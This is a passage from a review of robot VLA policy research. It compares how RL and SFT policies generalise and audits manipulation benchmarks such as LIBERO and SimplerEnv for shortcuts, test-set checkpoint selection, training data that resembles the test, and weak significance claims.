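The two-object test allows a crude estimate of how well each policy used the instruction. If a policy handles an object equally well when a second one is present, its success rate with two objects equals its success rate with one multiplied by how often it chooses the correct object. This gives 66% correct choices for SFT (29.7/45.3) and 81% for RL (57.8/71.4). A policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly about half the time. The estimates are uncertain by about 17 points for SFT and 12 for RL, so the difference between them could be due to chance, and SFT may have hardly used the instruction. The second object might also get in the gripper's way, in which case both policies chose correctly more often than estimated.

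### Whether the visual robustness is comparable

Liu and colleagues write that SFT and RL "perform comparably" on the visual tests. This fairly describes the absolute drops in success rate, which are 6.2 points for SFT and 9.4 for RL on the unseen table, and 27.6 and 27.1 under strong noise. It is wrong about the success rates themselves. RL leads in both tabulated visual tests, by 12.5 points on the unseen table and 16.2 under strong noise.

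The two descriptions fit together because RL started ahead:

RL's lead in the test = RL's lead in-distribution + (SFT's absolute drop − RL's absolute drop)

On the unseen table, RL's advantage in points is 12.5 = 15.7 + (6.2 − 9.4), so its 15.7-point lead from training shrank by 3.2 points. With a new robot pose, the advantage is 45.8 = 15.7 + (44.2 − 14.1), so the lead grew by 30.1 points. The lead from training accounts for about a third of RL's advantage with a new robot pose and 60% of its advantage with unseen objects. On the unseen table, it is larger than the advantage that remains.

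Relative drop replaces these differences with ratios. RL succeeds 1.20 times as often as SFT in-distribution and 1.17 times as often on the unseen table, so its relative drop on the table is slightly larger, at 10.0% against 7.9%. Under strong noise the ratio rises to 1.32, so RL's relative drop is smaller. Relative drop therefore favors SFT on the new table and RL under noise, but the data can't establish that either method is more robust to new tables, because with 192 rollouts per condition the difference between the two absolute drops on the unseen table has a margin of error of about 11 points.

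The strength of the evidence for the semantic result also depends on the measure. With unseen objects, RL's absolute drop is 10.4 points smaller than SFT's, but the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so it could be due to chance. In relative terms, RL keeps 76% of its successes and SFT keeps 58%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Only the new robot pose produces a wide gap on both measures.

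RL looks less robust than SFT if we compare how much their failure rates grow, even in the test where RL does best. SFT fails in 21.9% of rollouts in-distribution and 66.1% with a new robot pose, a factor of 3.0, while RL goes from 6.2% to 20.3%, a factor of 3.3. Few people would conclude from this that RL is less robust, but the calculation is no less legitimate than the relative drop in successes. A ratio of failures makes a policy that starts close to perfect look worse, much as a ratio of successes does to one that starts near zero.

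A similar problem arose on a physical robot in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (Sharma, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which compared vision encoders, the networks that turn camera images into features for a policy. Adding two distractors to the scene lowered average success over three tasks from 81.3% to 52.8% with their own encoder, CAIP, and from 36.1% to 28.5% with an encoder from the Qwen3.5 model. CAIP had the higher success rate with distractors, but also the larger absolute drop (28.5 points against 7.6) and relative drop (35% against 21%). Sharma and colleagues call CAIP the most robust "in absolute terms", which can only refer to its success rate. They add that the weaker encoder had less room to degrade, which explains its smaller absolute drop but not its smaller relative drop.

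The results by task explain most of it. When the robot had to turn on a lamp, the Qwen encoder scored 8% with and without distractors, while CAIP fell from 75% to 33% when distractors were added. On dispensing soap, where both usually succeeded, the relative drops were nearly equal, at 17% for Qwen and 15% for CAIP.

Someone choosing a policy for a new table should take the one with the higher success rate there, which in Liu and colleagues' study is the RL policy. To find out whether RL makes a policy less dependent on the table's appearance, it is better to compare the drops in success rate, preferably between policies with the same in-distribution success rate. One way to do that would be to stop RL training early, when in-distribution success reaches SFT's 78.1%, and run the held-out tests on that version.

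### A claim that conflicts with the appendix

In one sentence of the study, Liu and colleagues write that at convergence RL performs comparably to the SFT baseline in the training setting and 42.6% better on unseen objects and tables. If the two policies really performed equally well in training, the choice between absolute and relative drop would hardly matter, because both measures would rank them the same way. All of RL's lead in the held-out tests would then be a gain in generalisation.

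The results in the appendix don't support this claim. RL leads by 15.7 points in-distribution, with a margin of error of only about 7 points. The 42.6% figure also doesn't match any result in the appendix. If it is a relative gain, the corresponding figures are 58% with unseen objects (71.4/45.3), 17% on unseen tables (84.4/71.9), and 33% for the two tests pooled. If it is a difference in percentage points, it is far above RL's lead in either test (26.1 points with unseen objects and 12.5 on unseen tables).

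The 42.6% figure most likely comes from another experiment. It appears with the results on the number of demonstrations, and "unseen objects and tables" may mean that both were new at once, a condition missing from the 15 tests. If each change reduces success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present, the appendix rates imply 42% success for SFT and 64% for RL when both change, a relative gain of about 54%. Given the uncertainty in all four rates, a relative gain of 42.6% is plausible for such a test.

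This doesn't justify the word "comparably", since the training setting should be the same in both experiments. Perhaps the experiments used different saved versions of the policies, or perhaps the word was used loosely for two curves that both ended high. The appendix is the safer source for judging generalisation because it gives both policies' success rates for every condition. Those rates show that RL improved both success in the training setting and robustness to some changes, so its whole lead can't be attributed to robustness.

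### Why RL may generalise better

In their conference talk, Liu and colleagues consider two explanations for the gap, one of which is that RL learns from more data. They tested this by increasing the demonstrations for SFT to 64,000, or about 1.26 million steps. This is similar to the amount of RL training, which gen-robot's *VLA-RL-Study*, the page for the released model, lists as about 1.5 million steps. SFT had already levelled off at 16,000 demonstrations, so the quantity of data does not account for the gap.

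They favour the explanation that RL covers a wider range of states. In their plots, the RL trajectories spread over more of the workspace and included more gripper orientations than the demonstrations did. A motion planner goes directly to the object, grasps it and carries it to the plate, so its demonstrations hardly ever show what to do after a missed grasp. A policy trained on them will sooner or later make a small mistake, reach a position that no demonstration covers, and then make a worse mistake. During RL, the policy constantly gets into such positions and earns the full reward only if it recovers.

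This account fits the results quite well. Exploration takes the arm to new places, which should help most when the arm starts in a new pose, and that is where SFT's drop is 30 points larger. Exploration can't show the policy a table that isn't in the training set, so both methods depend on the same 16 tables for visual variety. According to Peng and colleagues, the study gives the same explanation for the visual result.

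The videos on the project page are also consistent with this explanation. In visual and semantic tests as well as execution tests, SFT policies often miss the object and move the empty gripper to the plate as if holding it, or grasp the object and stop. If these failures are typical, part of RL's semantic advantage comes from better recovery, and the policy may understand new objects no better than before. But Liu and colleagues show only two examples per test, and in the second, RL always succeeds and SFT always fails, so the videos can't be used to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

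RL's wider coverage also changes what the robot-pose test measures. The test's starting poses are outside the distribution of starting poses used in training, but RL may have passed through many of them while exploring. If so, they were familiar states for RL but not for SFT, and the 45.8-point lead, though still real, would show that RL broadened the training distribution, not that it generalised further beyond it.

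The evidence doesn't isolate coverage as the cause, because the two methods also have different objectives. RL rewards success, whereas SFT rewards agreement with the planner. Using successful rollouts of the RL policy as demonstrations for SFT could separate the two explanations. If the resulting policy handled new robot poses about as well as RL does, coverage would be the better explanation, and engineers might get much of the benefit with less effort by adding planner demonstrations that start from odd positions or recover from a missed grasp. If performance stayed near 34%, the objective or the process of trial and error would explain RL's advantage.

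### Adding visual robustness to RL

If RL gives no special protection against visual changes, the training objective might supply it. Peng and colleagues developed a method for this, PAIR-VLA, which adds two terms to PPO. For each camera image, the simulator produces two altered versions. One removes the distractors and replaces the background, so the robot should act exactly as before. The other moves or turns the target object, so it should act differently. The loss to be minimised is

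L = L_PPO + α × L_inv + β × L_sens

L_inv is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for the original image and for the version with a new background. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, so minimising L_inv teaches the policy to ignore the background. L_sens is the negative of the same divergence for the version with the moved object, so training pushes those two sets of probabilities apart, and a cap limits how far. The weights α and β set the strength of the two terms.

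Peng and colleagues followed Liu and colleagues in how they split tables and objects between training and testing. Their training scene differs in having one distractor on the table. They compared PPO with and without the extra terms on two VLAs, averaging three runs of 128 rollouts each:

| Held-out condition | OpenVLA, PPO | OpenVLA, PAIR-VLA | π0.5, PPO | π0.5, PAIR-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
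| Table texture | 87.0% | 94.5% | 63.5% | 80.2% |
| Lighting | 72.1% | 80.5% | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Target position | 83.6% | 90.6% | 56.5% | 69.4% |
| Two to eight distractors | 68.9% | 82.4% | 36.5% | 50.2% |
| Average | 77.9% | 87.0% | 46.3% | 62.9% |

The lighting result is the strongest sign of generalisation. Success under new lighting rose by 8 points for OpenVLA and 23 for π0.5, even though the lighting never varied in training or in the altered images. Peng and colleagues class all four conditions as visual, although a new target position is also an execution perturbation.

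They also tested each term separately on π0.5. The term for ignoring the background raised average success by 12.6 points, the term for responding to a moved object raised it by only 1.7, and the two together raised it by 16.6. The moved-object term reduced success with new target positions from 56.5% to 53.3%, even though it trains on moved targets. Teaching a policy to respond differently to a moved object evidently doesn't teach it the correct response, which still has to come from the reward.

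As with Liu and colleagues' results, part of the new method's advantage in the held-out conditions may come from a better policy overall, because the method also improved in-distribution training. With OpenVLA, it reached 90% success in 80 training steps, while ordinary PPO took about 240.

An experiment on camera angle avoids this difficulty because the two methods start nearly level. π0.5 was trained with camera rotations of up to 20 degrees, and within that range PAIR-VLA succeeded in 70.4% of rollouts and PPO in 71.0%. At 28 degrees, the rates were 32.9% and 20.6%, which are absolute drops of 37.4 and 50.3 points and relative drops of 53% and 71%. PAIR-VLA does better on all three measures, so its 12-point lead at 28 degrees is a gain in robustness. The gain is partial, since PAIR-VLA still loses over half its successes 8 degrees beyond the training range.

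Peng and colleagues chose the weights α and β separately for each VLA, and they published a comparison of four values of α scored on the same four held-out conditions. If those scores also guided the final choice, the conditions were no longer fully held out, and the averages in the table would be somewhat optimistic.

### How far the comparison reaches

Liu and colleagues acknowledge three limits: they studied only one type of task, used demonstrations from a motion planner, and ran all the tests in simulation.

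Using a planner to generate the demonstrations probably affects the main result most. People who steer a robot by hand hesitate, approach from different angles and correct their mistakes, so their demonstrations cover states that an efficient planner avoids. SFT on 16,000 human demonstrations might cope better with a new robot pose, although collecting that many would be slow and expensive. The 45.8-point lead is best read as RL's advantage over imitating this planner.

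The semantic result is also limited because the study uses only one type of task. Every instruction is to put one object on another, so the tests vary the nouns and phrasing but never require a new skill. RL's success in these tests doesn't imply that its gains carry over in general, and other RL methods have produced training gains that disappeared in deployment.

The evidence from physical robots is more recent and comes from overlapping groups of researchers. In their talk, Liu and colleagues report that RL can also help a policy transfer from simulation to a real arm without further training, and they extend the comparison to opening articulated objects. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined RL in simulation with a training term that keeps the policy close to real demonstrations, and report a 24% gain in real-world success for OpenVLA. The need for this term suggests that training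 in simulation can also pull a policy away from what works on the real robot. Peng and colleagues worked only in simulation, and PAIR-VLA relies on the simulator to mark which pixels belong to the robot, the target and the plate. They suggest that image-segmentation software could do this on real images, but whether the gains would persist when the software makes errors is untested.

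## The 2026 audit of five benchmarks: what near-perfect scores can and cannot show

In the pick-and-place comparison, RL led SFT by 12 to 46 points, gaps large enough to detect with about 200 rollouts per condition. The leading policies on LIBERO are much closer together. Kadam and Parsa's (2026) survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models*, lists average success rates of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 97.9% for Qwen-VLA, about 98% for X-VLA and 98.6% for SimVLA. LIBERO is saturated, meaning leading policies score so near 100% that the benchmark hardly separates them. Researchers still rely on it heavily, and Jiang and colleagues counted 79 papers that reported LIBERO results in March 2026 alone.

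Jiang and colleagues audit LIBERO and four other simulated benchmarks. CALVIN tests policies on chains of five instructions at a table, SimplerEnv reproduces physical robot set-ups in simulation, RoboCasa consists of kitchen tasks, and RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 two-arm tasks with varied clutter, lighting and backgrounds. Ideally, the audit would train many policies on the same demonstrations and check whether each benchmark ranks them in the same order as a representative set of real tasks. Because nobody has agreed on such a set and retraining every policy would cost too much, Jiang and colleagues instead look for four reasons a score may not reflect the ability people take it to show. A policy may score well through a shortcut, its lead may be too small to distinguish from chance, it may fit a narrow test too closely, or its developers may have collected training data very close to the test conditions.

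### A small policy that cannot read

To look for shortcuts, Jiang and colleagues built a probe, a deliberately simple policy with about 90 million parameters. It joins DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder, to a small network that outputs actions. It has no large-scale training on robot data and no language encoder. The probe looks up a vector by task number instead of reading the instruction as a VLA does. This vector starts out random and is trained only on the demonstrations, so it carries no prior knowledge of what the words mean.

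For each benchmark, the table compares the probe with a widely cited VLA and with the best published result, excluding policies fine-tuned with RL. CALVIN scores are the average number of tasks completed in a chain of five.

| Test | Probe | Widely cited VLA | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 84.7% (OpenVLA) | 99.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 88.4% (OpenVLA) | 100.0% |
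| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 79.2% (OpenVLA) | 99.5% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 53.7% (OpenVLA) | 98.8% |
| CALVIN, unseen table scene | 3.24 | 2.48 (RoboFlamingo) | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised scenes | 59.4% | 72.8% (X-VLA) | 96.1% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 49.6% (GR00T-N1) | 79.2% |
| SimplerEnv | 0.0% | 95.8% (X-VLA) | 97.9% |

The probe is within a point of the best published score on three of the four LIBERO suites, and it beats OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, on all four. This is possible because each suite uses the same ten sentences in training and testing. A policy only has to distinguish ten tasks, and a task number identifies them as well as a sentence does. A high LIBERO score is therefore not evidence that a policy understands language, nor that it needed a large model or large-scale training on robot data. Kadam and Parsa note that three of the VLAs near the top, VLA-0,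 VLA-Adapter and SimVLA, reached their scores without any robot pretraining.

None of this proves that high-scoring VLAs lack these abilities, as Jiang and colleagues say explicitly. They compare LIBERO to a written driving test that someone can pass by memorising the answers. Passing isn't evidence that a person can drive, but many people who pass drive well. Finding out whether a particular VLA understands its instructions takes a different test, such as one with instructions it has never seen.

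The probe's high scores on LIBERO prove that a shortcut exists there, but its low scores on the other benchmarks are weaker evidence, because this policy may have missed a shortcut that exists. The RoboCasa version also had a smaller image encoder and learned each task separately from 50 demonstrations. On SimplerEnv, where the probe never succeeded, Jiang and colleagues reached a near-perfect score another way, by changing the training data. On CALVIN, the probe matches some widely used policies but falls about 1.5 tasks short of the best, so the results don't support the claim in their discussion that it matches the state of the art.

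### Looking up the nearest demonstration

Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, went further and did without policy training. Their method, k-nearest-neighbour retrieval, looks for moments in the demonstrations that resemble the current one and repeats what the person did next. It works as follows:

1. Store every second frame of 1,693 LIBERO demonstrations, about 137,000 in all, each with the short series of actions that followed it.
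2. During a rollout, measure the distance d between the current situation and each stored frame. The distance combines the camera images, the arm's state, the instruction, the elapsed time and the recent past.
3. Take the k closest frames, with at most one from any demonstration. The main version uses k = 13.
4. Average their actions, giving frame i a weight proportional to exp(−dᵢ/τ), so that closer frames count for more. The setting τ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.

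The image comparison uses features from ResNet-18, a small network trained to classify ordinary photographs. The main version also gives less weight to frames whose actions differ from the majority, and it repeats the search at every step.

Grachev and colleagues ran this method and nine public VLAs on 2,000 LIBERO rollouts each. The table shows four of the VLAs.

| | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
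|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 88.0% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 81.4% | 91.7% |
| Retrieval, instruction ignored | 77.6% | 99.6% | 8.8% | 72.4% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.7% |
| X-VLA | 94.6% | 98.6% | 92.6% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| π0-FAST | 90.4% | 93.8% | 90.6% | 87.4% | 90.6% |
| SmolVLA | 78.8% | 92.2% | 88.0% | 69.6% | 82.2% |

Retrieval does better on average than SmolVLA and π0 and about as well as π0-FAST. The row without the instruction also shows whether each suite requires the instruction. *DIVA* (2026), a paper on a newer VLA method, describes LIBERO-Object as a suite that isolates recognition and manipulation across kinds of object. Yet retrieval succeeds in 99.6% of its rollouts without an instruction specifying which object to pick up, presumably because the arrangement of the scene reveals the target. The exception is LIBERO-Goal, whose ten tasks share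 one scene. Without the instruction, the success rate there is 8.8%, about the rate expected from choosing one of the ten goals at random.

Retrieval explains most of a VLA's score if one counts successes, but much less if one counts failures. Retrieval succeeds in 91.7% of rollouts and π0.5 in 97.7%, so retrieval accounts for most of the successes. But retrieval fails in 8.3% of rollouts and π0.5 in 2.3%, so the VLA's failure rate is nearly three quarters lower. On LIBERO-Long, where tasks have several stages, retrieval fails in 18.6% of rollouts and π0.5 in 3.8%. The differences among the leading policies lie in these last few percentage points, which plain retrieval doesn't reach.

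The success of retrieval also does not mean that VLAs work by retrieving. Grachev and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing the actions of eight VLAs with those retrieval would have chosen in the same situations. Five of the VLAs matched retrieval more closely than human demonstrations held out of the memory did. They conclude that the VLAs stay close to the demonstrated actions. That seems right, but some of the agreement would occur with any good imitator, because retrieval and, in effect, a trained policy both average over several people's movements, whereas a single held-out demonstration keeps its own quirks.

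The retrieval method depends on a demonstration close to every test situation. With a tenth of the demonstrations, its success rate fell to 77.4%. On LIBERO-Plus, a perturbed version of the benchmark, its success rate fell less than that of any of the nine VLAs, but Grachev and colleagues point out that those perturbations largely leave the required movements unchanged. They recommend that papers report a retrieval baseline next to a VLA's score, which would take little effort and give readers a reference point. On LIBERO, for example, a VLA that scores 94% beats retrieval by only about two points.

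### Choosing a checkpoint on the test

Jiang and colleagues ran several checkpoints of the probe, which are copies saved at intervals during training, on each LIBERO suite and reported the best one. LIBERO has no separate validation set, so they chose the checkpoint on the same test that they reported. They disclose this and argue that the benchmark's failure to prevent it is a weakness that other submitters could exploit too. They also published the scores of the last checkpoint, which involve no selection.

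| | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Best published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.8% |
| Object | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |
| Goal | 98.8% | 94.8% | 99.5% |
| Long | 92.4% | 88.0% | 98.8% |
| Average | 97.6% | 95.1% | |

The last checkpoint is within a point of the record on only one suite, LIBERO-Object, and falls 4.7 points short on LIBERO-Goal. It isn't clear which column is the fairer comparison, because the record scores may also come from selected checkpoints. The claim that a shortcut exists holds with either column, because even the last checkpoint beats OpenVLA on every suite, by 34 points on LIBERO-Long.

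Picking the checkpoint with the best score inflates the reported result even when no checkpoint is really better than another. Suppose ten checkpoints would each succeed 97% of the time in the long run. Over 500 rollouts each, their observed success rates would vary with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If they vary independently, the best of the ten will on average score a little over one point too high, which is about as large as the gap between many of the top policies.

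The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of starting states and report the score on another. Grachev and colleagues came close to this when they tuned their retrieval method on only the last 10 of each task's 50 official starting states, then checked it on the other 40. Success was 91.6% on those 40 and 91.7% on all 50, so the tuning hardly inflated the result.

### New positions from the training range

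Policies can also overfit a benchmark over many papers, as developers keep the changes that raise their scores. Jiang and colleagues distinguish sample overfitting, in which policies fit the particular starting states in the official test, from distribution overfitting, in which they fit the narrow range those states are drawn from.

To test for sample overfitting, the audit drew new starting states from LIBERO's generator and ran 10,000 new rollouts per policy. SimVLA scored 97.3% on the official states and 97.6% on the new ones, π0.5 scored 97.6% and 97.4%, and Spatial Forcing scored 97.8% and 97.2%. All three differences could be due to chance, so these policies have evidently not memorised the official states. But the generator moves objects only slightly, so the new states closely resemble the old ones, and the result is only weak evidence of how the policies would perform if a bowl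 stood somewhere else on the table.

To test for distribution overfitting, Jiang and colleagues moved CALVIN's blocks from their fixed test poses to other poses within the training range. They kept everything else the same, including the 1,000 chains of instructions.

| Policy | Official poses | New poses | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 1.03 | 25% |
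| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 23% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 0.50 | 21% |

With the new poses, X-VLA completed the full chain of five tasks in 459 of 1,000 attempts, down from 709. Using different instruction chains with the official poses changed the scores by at most 0.11 tasks, so the block poses caused the drop.

Jiang and colleagues observe that later policies show greater absolute drops, which would be consistent with each generation adapting further to the benchmark. But the relative drops are nearly equal, and three policies provide little evidence of a trend. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that the official poses may be easier than most poses in the range, with blocks that are well separated and within comfortable reach. If so, even a policy whose developers had never looked at the official test would do worse on the new poses, and by a similar proportion. Either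 way, the official score overstates how well these policies handle the positions they trained on, though it ranks the three in the same order as the new poses do.

The audit changed a SimplerEnv task in which the robot stacks a green block on a yellow one. It swapped the colours in the instruction, raised the blocks on support blocks, or resampled the positions of the blocks and the arm.

| Policy | Official | Colours swapped | New positions | Blocks raised |
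|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 55.6% | 31.3% |
| DB-MemVLA | 44.8% | 47.6% | 38.9% | 27.4% |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 9.7% | 10.8% | 22.2% |

The two weaker policies' scores fall most when the colours or positions change, while the two stronger policies' scores fall most when the blocks sit higher. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the single fixed camera makes height hard to judge, which may lead a policy to act as if every block rests on the table.

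They classify all three changes as in-distribution and therefore attribute the drops to overfitting. The evidence for this is weaker here than on CALVIN. Of the 53,192 physical-robot demonstrations used for training, 41 have the official colour order and 30 have the reverse. The two orders are about equally common, but both are so rare that a policy could fail on either for lack of training examples. The evidence that the raised blocks are in-distribution is that words such as "tower" appear in a few hundred instructions, which doesn't establish how often a robot had to stack blocks at that height.

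### Training data from beside the test

SimplerEnv has another weakness, which comes from its purpose. Policies usually learn from demonstrations on a physical robot and then face a simulated copy of the set-up, so a high score looks like generalisation from one to the other. But the benchmark doesn't restrict the training data. Jiang and colleagues took advantage of this as follows:

1. They took the 24 fixed starting positions of each of the four official tasks.
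2. Around each position they generated five scripted demonstrations in the same simulator, moving the objects by up to 2.5 millimetres and turning them by up to 15 degrees. This gave 120 demonstrations per task.
3. They trained a separate policy for each task, with 22 million parameters and no pretraining on robot data.
4. They ran the policies from the official positions.

The four policies together succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts (94.8%), one fewer than the 92 of 96 (95.8%) reported for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters and broad pretraining. The probe, which has a similar design but was trained on the physical-robot demonstrations, scored zero, so the high score comes from where the data was collected.

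Jiang and colleagues call this a proof that such a policy exists, not an unbiased estimate of its success rate, because they adjusted their demonstration generator until it worked on these positions. It also isn't a controlled comparison with X-VLA, since scores can depend on the time allowed as well as the training data. When they tested every policy on the stacking task with the standard limit of 60 steps, X-VLA succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts. X-VLA's published total allows at most four failures, which implies a success rate of at least 83% on stacking. They note that the published scores for several of the policies used longer limits, which may explain the difference.

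They propose that the benchmark should either restrict the training data or require each submission to state how close its training data is to the test. Either rule would help readers distinguish a policy that handled a gap between training and test from one that never faced that gap, though SimplerEnv scores would still not prove generalisation. Whether those scores predict results on physical robots is a separate question.

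### Is 98% better than 97%?

Suppose that policy A succeeds in 485 of a suite's 500 rollouts and policy B in 490. The authors of B claim a new record of 98%, one point above A. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is

0.98 − 0.97 ± 1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/500 + 0.97 × 0.03/500)

or 1.0 ± 1.9 points. B could be almost a point worse than A or nearly three points better. The number of rollouts per policy needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of one point is

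n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.98 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.03) / 0.01²

which is about 3,800. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 sets the 80% chance of detection.

Paired evaluation can compare the two policies better. LIBERO supplies fixed starting states, so both policies can attempt the same 500. States where both succeed or both fail don't help decide which policy is better, so the comparison depends on how often B succeeds where A fails (a win for B) and how often A succeeds where B fails (a loss). If A succeeds 485 times and B 490 times, B always has five more wins than losses, but the number of wins and losses can vary.

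| States where both fail | B's wins | B's losses | One-sided exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 0.21 |

In the table, p is the probability of at least that many wins if each disagreement were decided by a coin toss. By the usual 5% standard, the top row supports the claim that B is better and the other two don't, although the published success rates would be identical. Pairing helps most when the policies fail on the same states. With ten wins and five losses per 500 states, detecting the gap would still take about 2,350 states. If the policies failed independently, pairing wouldn't reduce the number of states needed.

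*Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) gives real counts of this kind, from a paired comparison of a new method with a baseline on LIBERO-Plus. When the camera moved, the version built on Ovis-U1 clearly beat the baseline, with 71 wins and 9 losses. The version built on Wan had 31 wins and 28 losses. Its three extra successes are weak evidence of a gain (one-sided p of about 0.4), but a reader who saw only that difference might count it as one.

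### What the published totals can prove

Most papers publish only totals, so Jiang and colleagues worked out what the totals alone can establish. Their test also compares the policies state by state, but it keeps the tasks separate. With S starting states per task, let s be the number of states of a task on which the policies disagree, and d the wins minus the losses on that task. If L is B's lead in total successes, the statistic is

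Z = L / √( S/(S − 1) × sum over tasks of (s − d²/S) )

and B's lead is significant at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645. More disagreement makes the denominator larger and the same lead less convincing.

Published totals fix L but not s or d. Jiang and colleagues therefore considered every set of outcomes compatible with the totals and derived two thresholds for the lead. No possible set of outcomes makes a lead below the lower threshold significant, while every possible set does so for a lead at or above the upper one. For a baseline of 485 successes in ten tasks with 50 states each, the thresholds are 3 and 8 successes. B's lead of 5 falls between them, so whether it is significant depends on the outcomes of the individual rollouts. B would need 493 successes, or 98.6%, to show a significant improvement from totals alone.

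These thresholds are slightly too low, because the test relies on an approximation that works poorly with few disagreements. Three wins and no losses pass the test, but the exact p is 0.125. With the exact test from the table above, the thresholds rise to 5 and 9.

Jiang and colleagues applied the upper threshold to papers that claimed a record. The lead was provably significant in 19.8% of the comparisons on LIBERO, 19.7% on SimplerEnv, 53.3% on RoboCasa and 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. They attribute part of the difference to RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 having fewer published results, which leaves their scores further apart. The other 80% of the LIBERO claims are not necessarily false. Many of the remaining leads might pass a paired test if researchers published the outcome of each trial, which Jiang and colleagues urge benchmarks to require.

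A provably significant lead can still be misleading. The audit compares each new score with the previous best listed in the same paper, which isn't always the highest in the literature. *PLaW-VLA* (2026), for instance, claims the highest average among the methods it lists, at 97.4%, but Qwen-VLA and SimVLA had reported 97.9% and 98.6%. The 5% significance level also doesn't account for versions of a method that its authors tried and discarded. Even a real gain in score may have little to do with the idea a paper proposes. Kadam and Parsa warn that new architectures usually come with different data, pretrained models and training schedules.

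Scores also change when someone else runs the policy. Jiang and colleagues ran SimVLA on the official states and measured 97.3%, down from the reported 98.6%. Grachev and colleagues measured 94.5% for X-VLA, down from a reported score of about 98%, though they used a public checkpoint that may differ from the original. Both differences exceed the one-point lead in the example, so a fair comparison requires running both policies in the same set-up rather than copying the older score from a paper.

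Hardware also has a small effect on results. Jiang and colleagues ran one policy from the same LIBERO starting state on computers with different processors. A tiny difference appeared in the simulator at the first step, reached the camera images at step 54 and the robot's actions at step 58, and changed whether the rollout counted as a success at step 88. The same policy can therefore succeed on one computer and fail on another. Such disagreements add noise to a paired test but don't favour either policy.

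### Averages that include solved tasks

A benchmark need not be saturated as a whole for saturation to distort its results. Take ten tasks with 50 rollouts each. Policies A and B both succeed 99% of the time on six of them. On the other four, A succeeds in 50% of rollouts and B in 70%. The averages are

A: 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 50 = 79.4%

B: 0.6 × 99 + 0.4 × 70 = 87.4%

A gap of 20 points on the tasks that separate the policies has shrunk to 8. The same happens across LIBERO's suites. The probe's best checkpoint is 6.4 points below the record on LIBERO-Long, but its average gap to the record over all four suites is only 2 points.

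The smaller gap, averaged over all ten tasks, isn't much weaker as evidence, because the solved tasks add almost no random variation and the margin of error shrinks along with the gap. Computed task by task, the result is 20 ± 9.4 points on the four harder tasks and 8 ± 3.9 on all ten. The average does obscure the size of the difference and where it occurs. The solved tasks also use up rollouts. If all 500 went to the four harder tasks, the result would be 20 ± 5.9.

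### When it is fair to leave solved tasks out

Dropping the solved tasks and reporting the rest is fair if the rule for dropping them doesn't depend on the results under comparison. A sound rule might exclude every task on which some earlier policy, not part of the comparison, succeeded in at least 95% of a separate set of rollouts. The researchers would set the 95% threshold before running anything, name the excluded tasks, and also report the average over all ten tasks.

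Choosing the tasks after seeing the results can make one policy appear better than an equally good one. Suppose policies A and B each succeed 90% of the time on all ten tasks. With 50 rollouts per task, the observed gap on any one task has a standard deviation of 6 points. If B's developers drop the four tasks where B compares worst, perhaps as uninformative, B will lead on the other six by about 3.6 points on average.

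A rule for dropping tasks can bias a comparison even if it is fixed in advance. Suppose baseline A and policy B each have a true success rate of 94% on every task, and the rule drops every task on which A scores 96% or more in the same rollouts that are reported. This removes tasks on which A was lucky, so A averages about 92% on the rest. B's rollouts played no part in the selection, so B still averages 94% and appears about two points better. Using separate rollouts to select the tasks removes this bias.

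Tests that measure a drop in performance should usually keep tasks that policies already solve. If a policy succeeds on a task 99% of the time, its score can barely improve, but it can fall a long way when the camera moves or an object changes place. LIBERO is therefore still a reasonable starting point for perturbation tests, even though its original scores no longer separate the leading policies.

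Researchers can also keep using a saturated benchmark but claim less from it. *APT* (2026), which proposes a way of pretraining a VLA to follow new instructions better, bases its claim of improvement on harder benchmarks and presents its 96.1% on LIBERO only as a check that the method hasn't damaged performance on familiar tasks. A score in the nineties is enough for this check, because a serious loss of ability would lower it substantially. Jiang and colleagues likewise consider the audited benchmarks useful for debugging and for comparing a policy with its own earlier versions.

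They also suggest that authors could cite the audit to justify replacing a benchmark that fails one of the four diagnostics with a stronger one. As with single tasks, the condition is that authors decide before running their policy. If they decide after a disappointing score, they are selecting on the result rather than avoiding a weak test, and readers can't tell which happened unless the authors recorded their choice in advance.

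## LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus: perturbing a benchmark that policies had nearly solved

LIBERO no longer separates the leading policies, but a policy that succeeds in 97% of rollouts can still do much worse when conditions change. Two groups published perturbed versions of the benchmark in October 2025. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou and colleagues) uses a notation that separates a task's instruction, scene and goal. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues) varies seven conditions over about 10,000 test tasks. Both groups measured severe drops in success and concluded that policies rely on memorised scenes and movements. The drops alone can't establish this, so both groups also ran control experiments, such as deleting the instruction or removing the object that the robot should pick up.

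### What each suite changes

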